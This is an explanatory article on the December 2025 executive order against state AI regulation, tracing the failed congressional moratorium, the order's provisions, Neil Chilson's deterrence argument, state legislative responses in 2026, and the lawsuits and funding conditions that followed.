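# Neil Chilson on Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

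## From the Senate's 99–1 vote to the executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to hold back state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the department lists as onerous, and two regulatory agencies to look into how federal rules might override state ones. Republicans in Congress had already failed twice that year to stop the states by statute.

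Neil Chilson, who supported the order, is a lawyer and computer scientist who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes a political and cultural climate friendly to new technologies. According to *About Neil* (2025), his witness biography for a House hearing, he practised telecommunications law before joining the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection and competition agency, in January 2014. He advised its acting chairman, Maureen Ohlhausen, and became the agency's chief technologist, or acting chief technologist according to an older Senate Rules Committee biography. His main account of the order is *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* (2025), a Substack post from the days after the signing.

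### Preemption, statutes and executive orders

Under preemption, valid federal law displaces state law. A statute that Congress passes within its constitutional powers overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. A federal agency can displace state law by regulation, but only with power that Congress has delegated to it.

A president acting alone cannot preempt state law. *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"*, by the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), explains that only Congress can legislate and so potentially preempt, and that the order therefore relies on other powers available to the president. An executive order instructs executive branch officials. It can tell the Attorney General to sue a state, but it cannot repeal the state's law. Mondaq's *Executive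 Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* points out that states can keep enforcing each of their AI laws until a court blocks it. A company subject to a California AI law therefore still had to comply with it after the order was signed on 11 December.

A statute would have done far more but is hard to pass, because an ordinary bill needs 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation, so Republicans first put their plan for the states into a budget bill.

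### The moratorium in Congress

The plan was a moratorium, or pause, on state AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed it in 2024. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed it by 215 votes to 214 as part of Trump's "One Big, Beautiful" budget bill. The moratorium's sponsors placed it in a section that gave the Commerce Department money to modernise federal computer systems (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*).

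The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Late changes exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties. A spokesperson for the House committee behind the text told IAPP that the exemption was meant to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material (*Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could also still apply consumer protection laws against fraud and deception that did not single out AI. Many existing laws were still at stake. The Markup cited a count by Stanford researchers of 131 AI regulations that 43 states had enacted since 2016, and put the number under threat in California alone at 20, with 30 more proposals before the legislature.

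In the Senate, the moratorium faced an obstacle in the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of reconciliation bills. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around the rule by making the ban a condition of federal funding. A state would have to pause its AI regulation to receive certain funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created the program in 2021 with about $42 billion to pay for broadband through the states.

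Senators disagreed about how much of that fund was at risk. Cruz first proposed to bar states that regulate AI from the whole $42 billion, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and a revised version covered only $500 million in new money for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian cleared the provision after the committee specified that the condition did not apply to the rest of the fund, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, argued in a Senate Commerce Committee press release (2025) that the rest was still at risk because the Commerce Secretary could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan unless the state took the new money, and the moratorium with it.

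Cruz had more trouble with a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a performer's voice without consent, and she did not want Congress to suspend it. On 29 June the two senators announced a compromise. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and it would exempt "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that cover conduct whether or not AI is involved. The text's examples included laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety and a person's voice or likeness. But such laws would be exempt only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

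Lawyers disagreed about what that qualifier would do. Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI read it as applying to every law on the list. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), they noted that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it would probably fail the test that Blackburn had accepted in order to save it. They also expected companies to be able to sue states directly to block enforcement, which would have repeatedly required courts to interpret "disproportionate." Chilson, however, told Reason that the expanded exemption made it more likely that the laws Blackburn cared about would be protected. Reason's article doesn't include his reasoning. Arnold and Bullock's objection rests on specific words in the text, and answering it would require showing either that the qualifier did not apply to the listed laws or that a law like the ELVIS Act could meet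 it.

The compromise lasted about a day. Late on 30 June Blackburn withdrew, saying that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". In the same statement, which Hendrix (2025) reproduced in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, she said she first wanted federal laws on children's online safety and privacy that would preempt state law. She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July 2025, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log for *Tuesday, July 1, 2025*. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

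The 99–1 vote overstates how many senators objected to limiting state AI laws. Cruz himself voted to strike the provision, after claiming that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes an opponent of the moratorium who thought that it might have survived only hours earlier. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* better shows the breadth of the opposition, listing 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Trump signed the budget bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

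Chilson told Reason that the outcome was disappointing but not surprising. He said Congress still "has a job to do to establish a federal framework" that would keep the country open for innovation. He made that remark more than five months before the order and did not mention the president in it.

### The leaked draft and the defense bill

The second attempt came in November, when Trump called on social media for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." He asked Congress to pass it either as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass, or as a separate bill.

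At almost the same time, on 19 November, the administration circulated a six-page draft order that offered a way to act without Congress. The draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy", soon leaked. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) describes its tools, which included nearly all of what Trump later signed: the litigation group, the Commerce Department's list of state laws, the condition on BEAD money, the tasks for two regulators and the call for legislation. The first objection was constitutional. "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop," said Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. Republicans in Congress also objected, on grounds of federalism, and the White House held the draft back, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation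 to the States Could Strangle AI*.

The plan to use the defense bill then failed. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that it "wasn't the best place for this to fit", though Republicans were "still looking at other places", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Scalise* (2025). A separate bill looked no more promising, since it would have needed 60 Senate votes, and Blackburn and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, were both opposed.

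Nine days later Trump signed the order. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes the final text as a revision of the delayed draft, with new limits on what the administration would ask Congress to preempt. Cruz stood beside Trump in the Oval Office with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who according to Chilson drove the effort. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes Trump as saying that AI developers needed "a central source of approval". The order does not create one, and it sets up no licensing body and places no duty on AI companies.

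### What the order contains

The order's official text (Federal Register, 2025) opens with three complaints about state regulation. The first is that fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups. The second is that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models. The order cites a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the administration says may force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The third is that some state laws reach beyond state borders and interfere with interstate commerce. As a remedy, the order calls for the administration to pursue a national standard with Congress. The order's other measures are meant for the period "until such a national standard exists".

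Chilson counts seven actions in the order, beginning with its statement of policy. They fall to different officials on different timetables.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No one | Statement of policy | None |
| 3 | Attorney General | Establish the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
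| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information | Issue a notice on BEAD funding | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All executive departments and agencies | Review their discretionary grants | None |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce Department identifies state laws under section 4 |
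| 7 | Chairman of the FTC | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Special Advisor for AI and Crypto; Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Prepare a legislative recommendation | None |

The one-sentence policy in section 2 is to sustain and enhance the United States' AI dominance through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". It requires no action by itself, but under the sections that follow, the administration goes after the state laws that conflict with it. Chilson calls these "conflicting State AI laws".

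The AI Litigation Task Force in section 3 exists only to challenge such laws in court. The order suggests challenging state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that the Attorney General otherwise judges them unlawful. The task force must consult White House advisers, including Sacks's office, about which laws to challenge.

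Section 4 requires the Commerce Department's evaluation to identify "onerous" state laws that conflict with the order's policy, and to specify which ones should be referred to the task force. The evaluation must at least cover laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The department may also name state laws that it considers good for innovation.

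Under section 5, states with laws on the same list are to lose their eligibility for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". These funds are what remains after a state has paid for its broadband construction projects. The remainder is large because the administration had pushed the states to build more cheaply. Broadband Breakfast put it at $21 billion across all states and territories, which is about half of the program and more than forty times the $500 million in the Senate's moratorium. The notice setting out this condition was due on the same day as the list. It must also explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens BEAD's mission of universal high-speed internet.

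The second half of section 5 extends beyond broadband. Every agency must review its discretionary grants and determine whether it may attach a condition to them. The condition would require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

Sections 6 and 7 cover the regulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telephone, broadcast and internet networks, must consider whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The chairman only has to open the question, and the FCC may decide against a standard. The FCC's deadline also depends on when the Commerce Department published its list. It was 9 June 2026 if the department published on the last permitted day, and later if the department published late.

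The FTC's task rests on the theory that a company deceives its customers if it obeys a state law requiring it to make a truthful output of its AI model less truthful. Federal law already prohibits deceptive business practices, so on this theory the company cannot obey both laws, and the federal one prevails. The FTC's policy statement "must explain the circumstances" in which federal law preempts state laws of this kind, so the order does not leave the agency to decide whether the theory is sound.

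Section 8 directs two White House officials to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but spare certain subjects, such as child safety. The order sets no deadline for the recommendation, although it is the only item that could lead to a statute that binds the states directly, like the one the House voted for in May.

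## Chilson's reading: making state AI laws more costly to pass

Chilson supports the order as a deterrent. In *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, he says that the order creates no new preemption and that the Justice Department could sue over unlawful state laws even before Trump signed it. In his view, the order gives states more to lose by passing a bad law.

Chilson writes that states had "faced little cost of any kind" for placing "vague, unworkable, and extraterritorial restrictions" on the people who develop, deploy and use AI. The result was fifty competing regimes for a technology that operates nationally and globally. The AI Litigation Task Force changes the incentives because a lawsuit costs a state money even if the state wins. Chilson accepts that this could chill state AI legislation in general. "That's the point," he writes, and states will "at least have a reason to think twice."

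According to the post's subtitle, the order slows the flood of state laws "without overreaching". Chilson's reasons are that the Justice Department must persuade a court that each law it challenges is already unlawful, and that the order is a stopgap until Congress acts.

The total number of state AI bills overstates how many would regulate AI companies. At the signing, Sacks cited more than 1,000 state bills, of which more than 100 had passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, sorted 980 bills in *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) and found that 295 of them, or 30%, placed obligations on industry.

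States also already faced costs when they legislated. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that the technology industry had sued over several state rules in the previous three years. Governors had also vetoed or otherwise derailed some of the broadest bills. Chilson's premise is more plausible if he means only that the federal government had imposed no cost.

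### Which laws count as "conflicting"

Chilson's category of "conflicting State AI laws" has no clear boundary. The order gives no test for what counts as "minimally burdensome", so the administration's officials decide which laws belong in the category. Laws they consider light or helpful to innovation fall outside it. Generally applicable laws appear to fall outside too, since the order refers only to "State AI laws", but it doesn't define that term.

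The order also lists subjects that the White House's proposal to Congress must leave to the states: child safety, AI data centers (apart from general permitting reforms), state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Chilson correctly presents these as limits on the proposed legislation. He thinks they show that supporters of preemption always meant to leave states an important role. The list does not limit the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so the Justice Department could still challenge a child safety law.

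Chilson has reservations about several of the tools. He calls the BEAD condition "one of the more legally risky areas" of the order and doesn't know how much money it involves. He expects the condition on other grants to have little effect, because agencies will not want to disturb their own programs. He thinks the FCC would be "a strange place" for AI disclosure rules. He never saw the FTC's deception authority used this way when he worked there, though the theory doesn't strike him as obviously wrong. The Federal Register text ties BEAD money only to the Commerce Department's list, so Chilson reads that clause too broadly when he says a state could lose the money if the task force challenged its law. Task force challenges matter only for the other grants.

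### The leaked draft and the signed order

Chilson told Reason that the signed order was "rhetorically less polarizing and legally more watertight" than the draft that leaked in November. Transformer published the full draft in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, so readers can check both claims against the texts.

| Subject | Leaked draft | Signed order | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
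| California's SB 53 | "Complex and burdensome", based on a "purely speculative suspicion" | Not mentioned | Tone |
| Supporters of state laws | Pursue "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" | Not mentioned | Tone |
| Task force's targets | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy | Instruction to officials |
| Commerce Department's list | Laws that conflict with the policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict with it; may also name laws that promote innovation | Instruction to officials |
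| BEAD money | States with listed laws lose non-deployment funds | States with listed "onerous" laws lose them | Wording, to match the new list |
| Other grants | No enforcement in any year when the state receives money | No enforcement during the grant's performance period | Contract terms |
| Proposal to Congress | No exemptions | Exempts child safety and other subjects | Substance of a future bill |

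The first half of his claim is right. The draft attacked SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it also attacked the motives of the people behind such laws. The signed order drops those passages. It adds that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. It still criticises Colorado's law, but replaces the draft's reference to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) with "ideological bias".

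The edits do much less to strengthen the order legally. The suggested grounds for lawsuits are the same in both versions, including the claim that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) had criticised in its analysis of the draft. The draft already limited the BEAD condition to what federal law allows. The FCC and FTC sections are almost identically worded.

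The narrower description of the task force's targets gives states no protection they could enforce, because both versions of the order end with a clause denying anyone a right to enforce it against the government. A suit against a state would have to rest on the Constitution or a federal statute, and its chances would not depend on how the order describes the target. The signed text also says that the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. That answers the complaint that Trump was trying to legislate alone, but it gives the agencies no new power.

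The exemptions are the only substantial addition to the draft, and the only change Chilson singles out in his post. They may make a federal bill easier to pass, but they don't help the government win a case. Removing SB 53 from the text also did little to protect that law, since the Commerce Department must still list laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) still predicted that the administration would target the California and New York laws on advanced models first.

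### What the states did in 2026

State politicians reacted defiantly to the order. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* reported that Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, promised to "see them in court" if the administration tried to enforce the order, and that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was going ahead with an "AI Bill of Rights". Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's law, called the order "a bunch of hot air" in News From The States' *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump’s efforts to stop them* (2025), and Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, still planned to introduce a chatbot bill in January.

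Legislatures then introduced more AI bills than in 2025, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, ABC News, 2026). But they passed slightly fewer, with 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). The number of states that had passed at least one fell more sharply, from 39 to 29.

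Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, thinks federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI laws, but there are other possible causes. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session on 1 July. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four states in the ten-state drop.

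If the funding threat had driven the fall, the states with the most broadband money to lose should have been the ones that held back, but the funding figures don't clearly show this. States without a new AI law had an average of $921 million in BEAD funding, against $742 million for states with one, and California accounts for the whole gap. Brennen expected California to pass AI laws later in the year, and counting it among the states with new laws changes the averages to $780 million for states without one and $874 million for states with one. The test is rough, because the executive order threatens only the non-deployment part of each state's money. Party control doesn't explain much either, since 61% of the states under full Republican control and 69% of those under full Democratic control had passed AI laws.

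The national figures therefore fit a modest deterrent effect but can't establish one. Better evidence comes from Virginia, where legislators said the order had stopped them. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chairs the House of Delegates' technology committee, required that AI bills not conflict with the state's data protection law, cost the state much money or clash with Trump's order. Virginia stood to lose more than $800 million in BEAD money, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

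Hayes's committee postponed a bill to restrict chatbots that encourage self-harm, and another to make health insurers disclose how they use AI to handle claims. Hayes turned his own bill, which would have created a kind of certification for trustworthy AI providers, into a study, citing the broadband threat, according to WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). Pluribus News' *AI legislation falters as White House applies pressure* reported that Virginia's Democratic majority tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills, partly because of the money.

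Hayes had other objections too, and told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound. Saddam Salim, the state senator behind the insurance bill, said in February that the funding worries were real. He later told Cardinal News that colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen" and that he didn't believe his bill would have cost Virginia the money. Nobody could be sure, because the Commerce Department had missed its March deadline for naming the onerous laws, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) noted. Some Missouri legislators also hesitated over funding, with $900 million at stake, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026).

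In Utah the White House intervened directly against HB 286, a Republican bill that would have imposed transparency and child safety requirements on large AI developers. The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the memo offered no legal objection. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that the Republican majority leader in the Utah House then moved to set the bill aside, and that it never received a final vote. A supporter told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion to doom the bill.

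The White House could have sent that memo without any executive order, so the Utah case shows the effect of pressure within the Republican party more than the effect of the order's tools. The pressure was also selective. Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes kept moving, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations advance*, and Republican leaders there said they objected to regulating how companies develop AI. Still, the memo made Michelle Maldonado, the sponsor of Virginia's chatbot bill, less sure that her bill was safe, as she had thought it was because it dealt with child safety.

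The failure of Florida's bill is harder to attribute to the order. The state Senate passed DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused to bring it to the floor. The Miami Herald reported that Perez cited Trump's order and told reporters that AI was "bigger than just one state", though he said the state would have to act if Congress didn't. He did not say that he feared a lawsuit or a loss of funds. According to News From The States, he had also opposed most of DeSantis's other ideas, so the bill might have failed without the order.

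None of these legislators blamed the cost of defending a lawsuit, the cost Chilson's argument relies on. By mid-June the Associated Press had found no sign that the administration had sued a state over an AI law or withheld any money. Virginia did hesitate, as Chilson predicted, but because of the broadband condition that he had called legally risky.

Despite the threat, fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight of them under full Republican control, by Brennen's count. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. Washington's law, for example, requires a companion chatbot to identify itself as non-human and to respond when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen suggests that the exemption for child safety may have made the order less of a deterrent,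 even though the exemption applies only to the proposal for Congress.

States retreated from broader rules. Colorado greatly scaled back its law on algorithmic discrimination, the only law that Trump's order criticises by name. But the order may only have hastened this retreat, since Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law in the summer of 2025, and a spokesperson for Governor Jared Polis had backed the moratorium in Congress that May. By July, only Illinois was close to joining California and New York in regulating advanced models. Its legislature passed a safety bill almost unanimously, and the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill goes further than either state's law by requiring yearly outside audits.

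Critics say the order works by intimidation. Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, called it "illegal federal coercion", and the Center for American Progress predicted in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the administration would use it to threaten states. The Brennan Center also thought the order was meant to intimidate, but dismissed it as "little more than political theater" because it gives the government no new legal power. Virginia shows that an order without legal power can still change what a legislature does.

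Chilson agrees with the critics that the order discourages states from passing AI laws, and he says this chilling effect is the point. He defends the order on the grounds that it targets the worst laws and that only a court can strike one down. The need for a court ruling protects a state that passes its law and defends it, but it doesn't help when legislators drop a bill in advance, because no court ever decides whether that bill was lawful. By Chilson's own reasoning, a lawsuit is costly even for a state that wins, so the order discourages lawful bills along with unlawful ones.

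## Whether the lawsuits and funding conditions are lawful

Chilson is sure that the order preempts no state law, but in *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* he raises legal questions about several of the order's tools and doesn't answer them.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Justice Department could already sue states, so in Chilson's view the AI Litigation Task Force adds a group that people can hold responsible for suing them. Chilson doesn't say in his post which constitutional argument should win. The first argument suggested in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

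The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this power also restricts the states, even on subjects where Congress has not legislated, a restriction known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses to protect local ones almost always fails. A law that treats them alike can still fail under Pike balancing, named after Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits. Arizona lost that case because it had required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in the state merely to help the state's growers.

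National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, and most of the farms that had to change were in other states. The Supreme Court rejected the pork producers' challenge. The majority treated discrimination as central to the doctrine and held that effects in other states are not enough to void a law. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh animal welfare against producers' costs, but a majority kept Pike balancing available.

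Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, calls the Commerce Clause argument "legally dubious" for the state laws that supporters of preemption most often criticise. Those supporters usually concede that the laws don't discriminate against out-of-state companies, so they have to rely on the *Pike* test, which asks whether a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has argued that bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which regulates advanced AI models, are unlikely to deliver the safety they promise. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment on which New York's legislature disagreed, and that no federal court is likely to overrule the legislature. He accepts that a state would probably lose if it burdened outside developers and exempted its own.

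The supporters' best answer is that AI differs from pork. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and sell the rest elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that it cannot split its Grok model this way, and that one state's rules could force it to change the product for the whole country. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against Colorado, likens AI to the internet, railways and highways, which need consistent national rules. It cites ACLU v. Johnson, a 1999 decision in which the federal appeals court that covers Colorado blocked a New Mexico law on online material harmful to minors.

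That precedent helps xAI, though it is 24 years older than Ross. The comparison also works better against a law that changes how a model behaves, which may well affect users everywhere, than against one like California's SB 53, which makes companies publish their safety protocols. A publication requirement affects other states far less, and Bullock notes that every leading developer already publishes such protocols.

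AI's national reach more easily supports the claim that Congress may regulate AI than the claim that state laws are already void. Pork also crosses state lines, and Congress could set a national standard for pig farming, but California's pork law survived because Congress hadn't set one and the Constitution alone didn't forbid the law. Chilson's post relies on AI's national reach to argue that Congress should legislate. Showing that state laws are void until it does takes a further argument, and the post offers none beyond describing some state restrictions as "extraterritorial".

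### Colorado's AI Act as a test case

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and to disclose how they managed the risk. Each violation could cost $20,000. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law was due to take effect on 30 June.

The law would pass the discrimination test. It applied to any developer doing business in Colorado, wherever it was based, and xAI did not claim that it favoured local companies. The complaint points out that xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all headquartered in California, but most of the farms burdened by the California law in Ross were also outside the state that passed it.

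xAI has a better argument about territory. The law protected any "Colorado resident", without requiring that the resident or the decision be in Colorado. The complaint imagines a resident who visits a healthcare company's office in another state, where someone uses Grok to make a medical decision. xAI could then be liable under Colorado law for something that happened entirely elsewhere. In Ross, the Supreme Court distinguished laws with mere effects outside the state from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions by people "with no connection to the State". In 2022 another federal appeals court applied a similar distinction against Minnesota, which had regulated bullion sales to its residents anywhere in the world.

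However, xAI acknowledges in its complaint that it has business customers and many registered users in Colorado. A court could protect xAI from liability for the out-of-state medical decision and still let Colorado enforce the law when an employer in Denver uses Grok to screen applicants.

Under Pike, xAI argues that it would have to alter and perhaps retrain Grok nationwide. It calls the law's benefits speculative because the legislature made no findings that AI systems were causing discrimination, and federal and Colorado civil rights laws already prohibit discriminatory results. To show that the burden is excessive, the complaint quotes Trump's order on the "patchwork" of state rules. That passage gives the administration's opinion and doesn't measure compliance costs.

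Colorado could reply that the act required precautions before anyone was harmed, while civil rights laws mostly give people a remedy afterwards. To rule for xAI, a judge would have to find that those precautions were worth very little. Judges were already reluctant to make such findings before Ross, and the territorial argument doesn't require one.

### What the Justice Department argued instead

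Attorney General Pam Bondi launched the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the order's deadline, according to BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join xAI's case against Colorado, and the court agreed. The department filed its own complaint in that case but did not start a separate lawsuit.

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the complaint rests entirely on the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts how states may treat people differently by race, sex and similar characteristics. The complaint doesn't use the Commerce Clause, and Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) add in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it never mentions the law's effects on other states. The department's announcement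 didn't mention the task force either.

The department's omission of the Commerce Clause argument doesn't prove that it thinks the argument is weak. xAI had already made it, and the department joined the case under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets the government intervene in equal protection cases. The department's use of a 1964 law does support Chilson's observation that it already had the power to challenge state laws.

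The department claims that Colorado compelled discrimination, because a developer held liable for unintended statistical disparities would have to adjust its model with race and sex in mind. It also claims that Colorado authorised discrimination, because the act exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) quoted its civil rights chief, Harmeet Dhillon, as saying that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal".

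The act covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, which makes the first claim harder to prove. Colorado can argue that it was asking developers to help prevent what other laws already forbade. If the department's theory is right anyway, it also puts older civil rights laws at risk, because they too cover some unintended disparities. The second claim is narrower and doesn't depend on the word "unlawful", but if the department wins on it, Colorado might lose only the exemption.

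The court hasn't had to decide either claim. On 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines and barred penalties for violations up to 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly asked for the pause, noting that the legislature might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

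Colorado repealed and replaced the act on 14 May, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)). The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, which had not introduced an amending bill when xAI sued. But the session was about to end, and Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had said since 2024 that they wanted to revise the law.

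The new law didn't end the case. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask for its injunction. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that in early October the suit was still pending and enforcement on hold, and that Weiser had scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October.

xAI has had less success against other states. A federal court in California refused to block that state's law on disclosing AI training data, and by late April the company had appealed. In July it sued over a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for creating fake nude images of people and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

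The Minnesota court refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and the company appealed the same day. The suit relied only on the First Amendment. Chilson had expected speech to matter. He wrote "First Amendment lawyers, start your engines" about the order's instruction to look for state laws that compel disclosures or changes to truthful outputs.

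### Conditions on broadband money and other grants

Congress may attach conditions to the money it gives states, within limits. In South Dakota v. Dole (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold a small share of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court also said that conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money, and not coercive. An agency can add a condition only if a statute authorizes it. The Senate's moratorium would have supplied that authority for AI, but an executive order can't.

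The order threatens only BEAD's non-deployment money, which pays for things other than building networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, withdrew its approval of states' plans for this money in June 2025, so it was already uncertain whether states would receive it.

Chilson says he doesn't know how far federal law permits the BEAD condition. He calls it legally risky because large telecommunications companies receive BEAD money from the states and could afford to sue if the administration applied the condition aggressively. That concern applies more to deployment money, which pays the companies that build the networks. The states have the most obvious reason to sue over the rest of the BEAD money.

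Their basic argument, as Bullock sets it out, is that Congress gave NTIA a formula for dividing the money but no power to withhold it for unrelated policy goals. The order tries to connect AI laws to the funding by stating that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband construction. Bullock finds this "hard to take seriously", because a transparency rule for AI companies has no obvious effect on whether an internet provider can lay cable.

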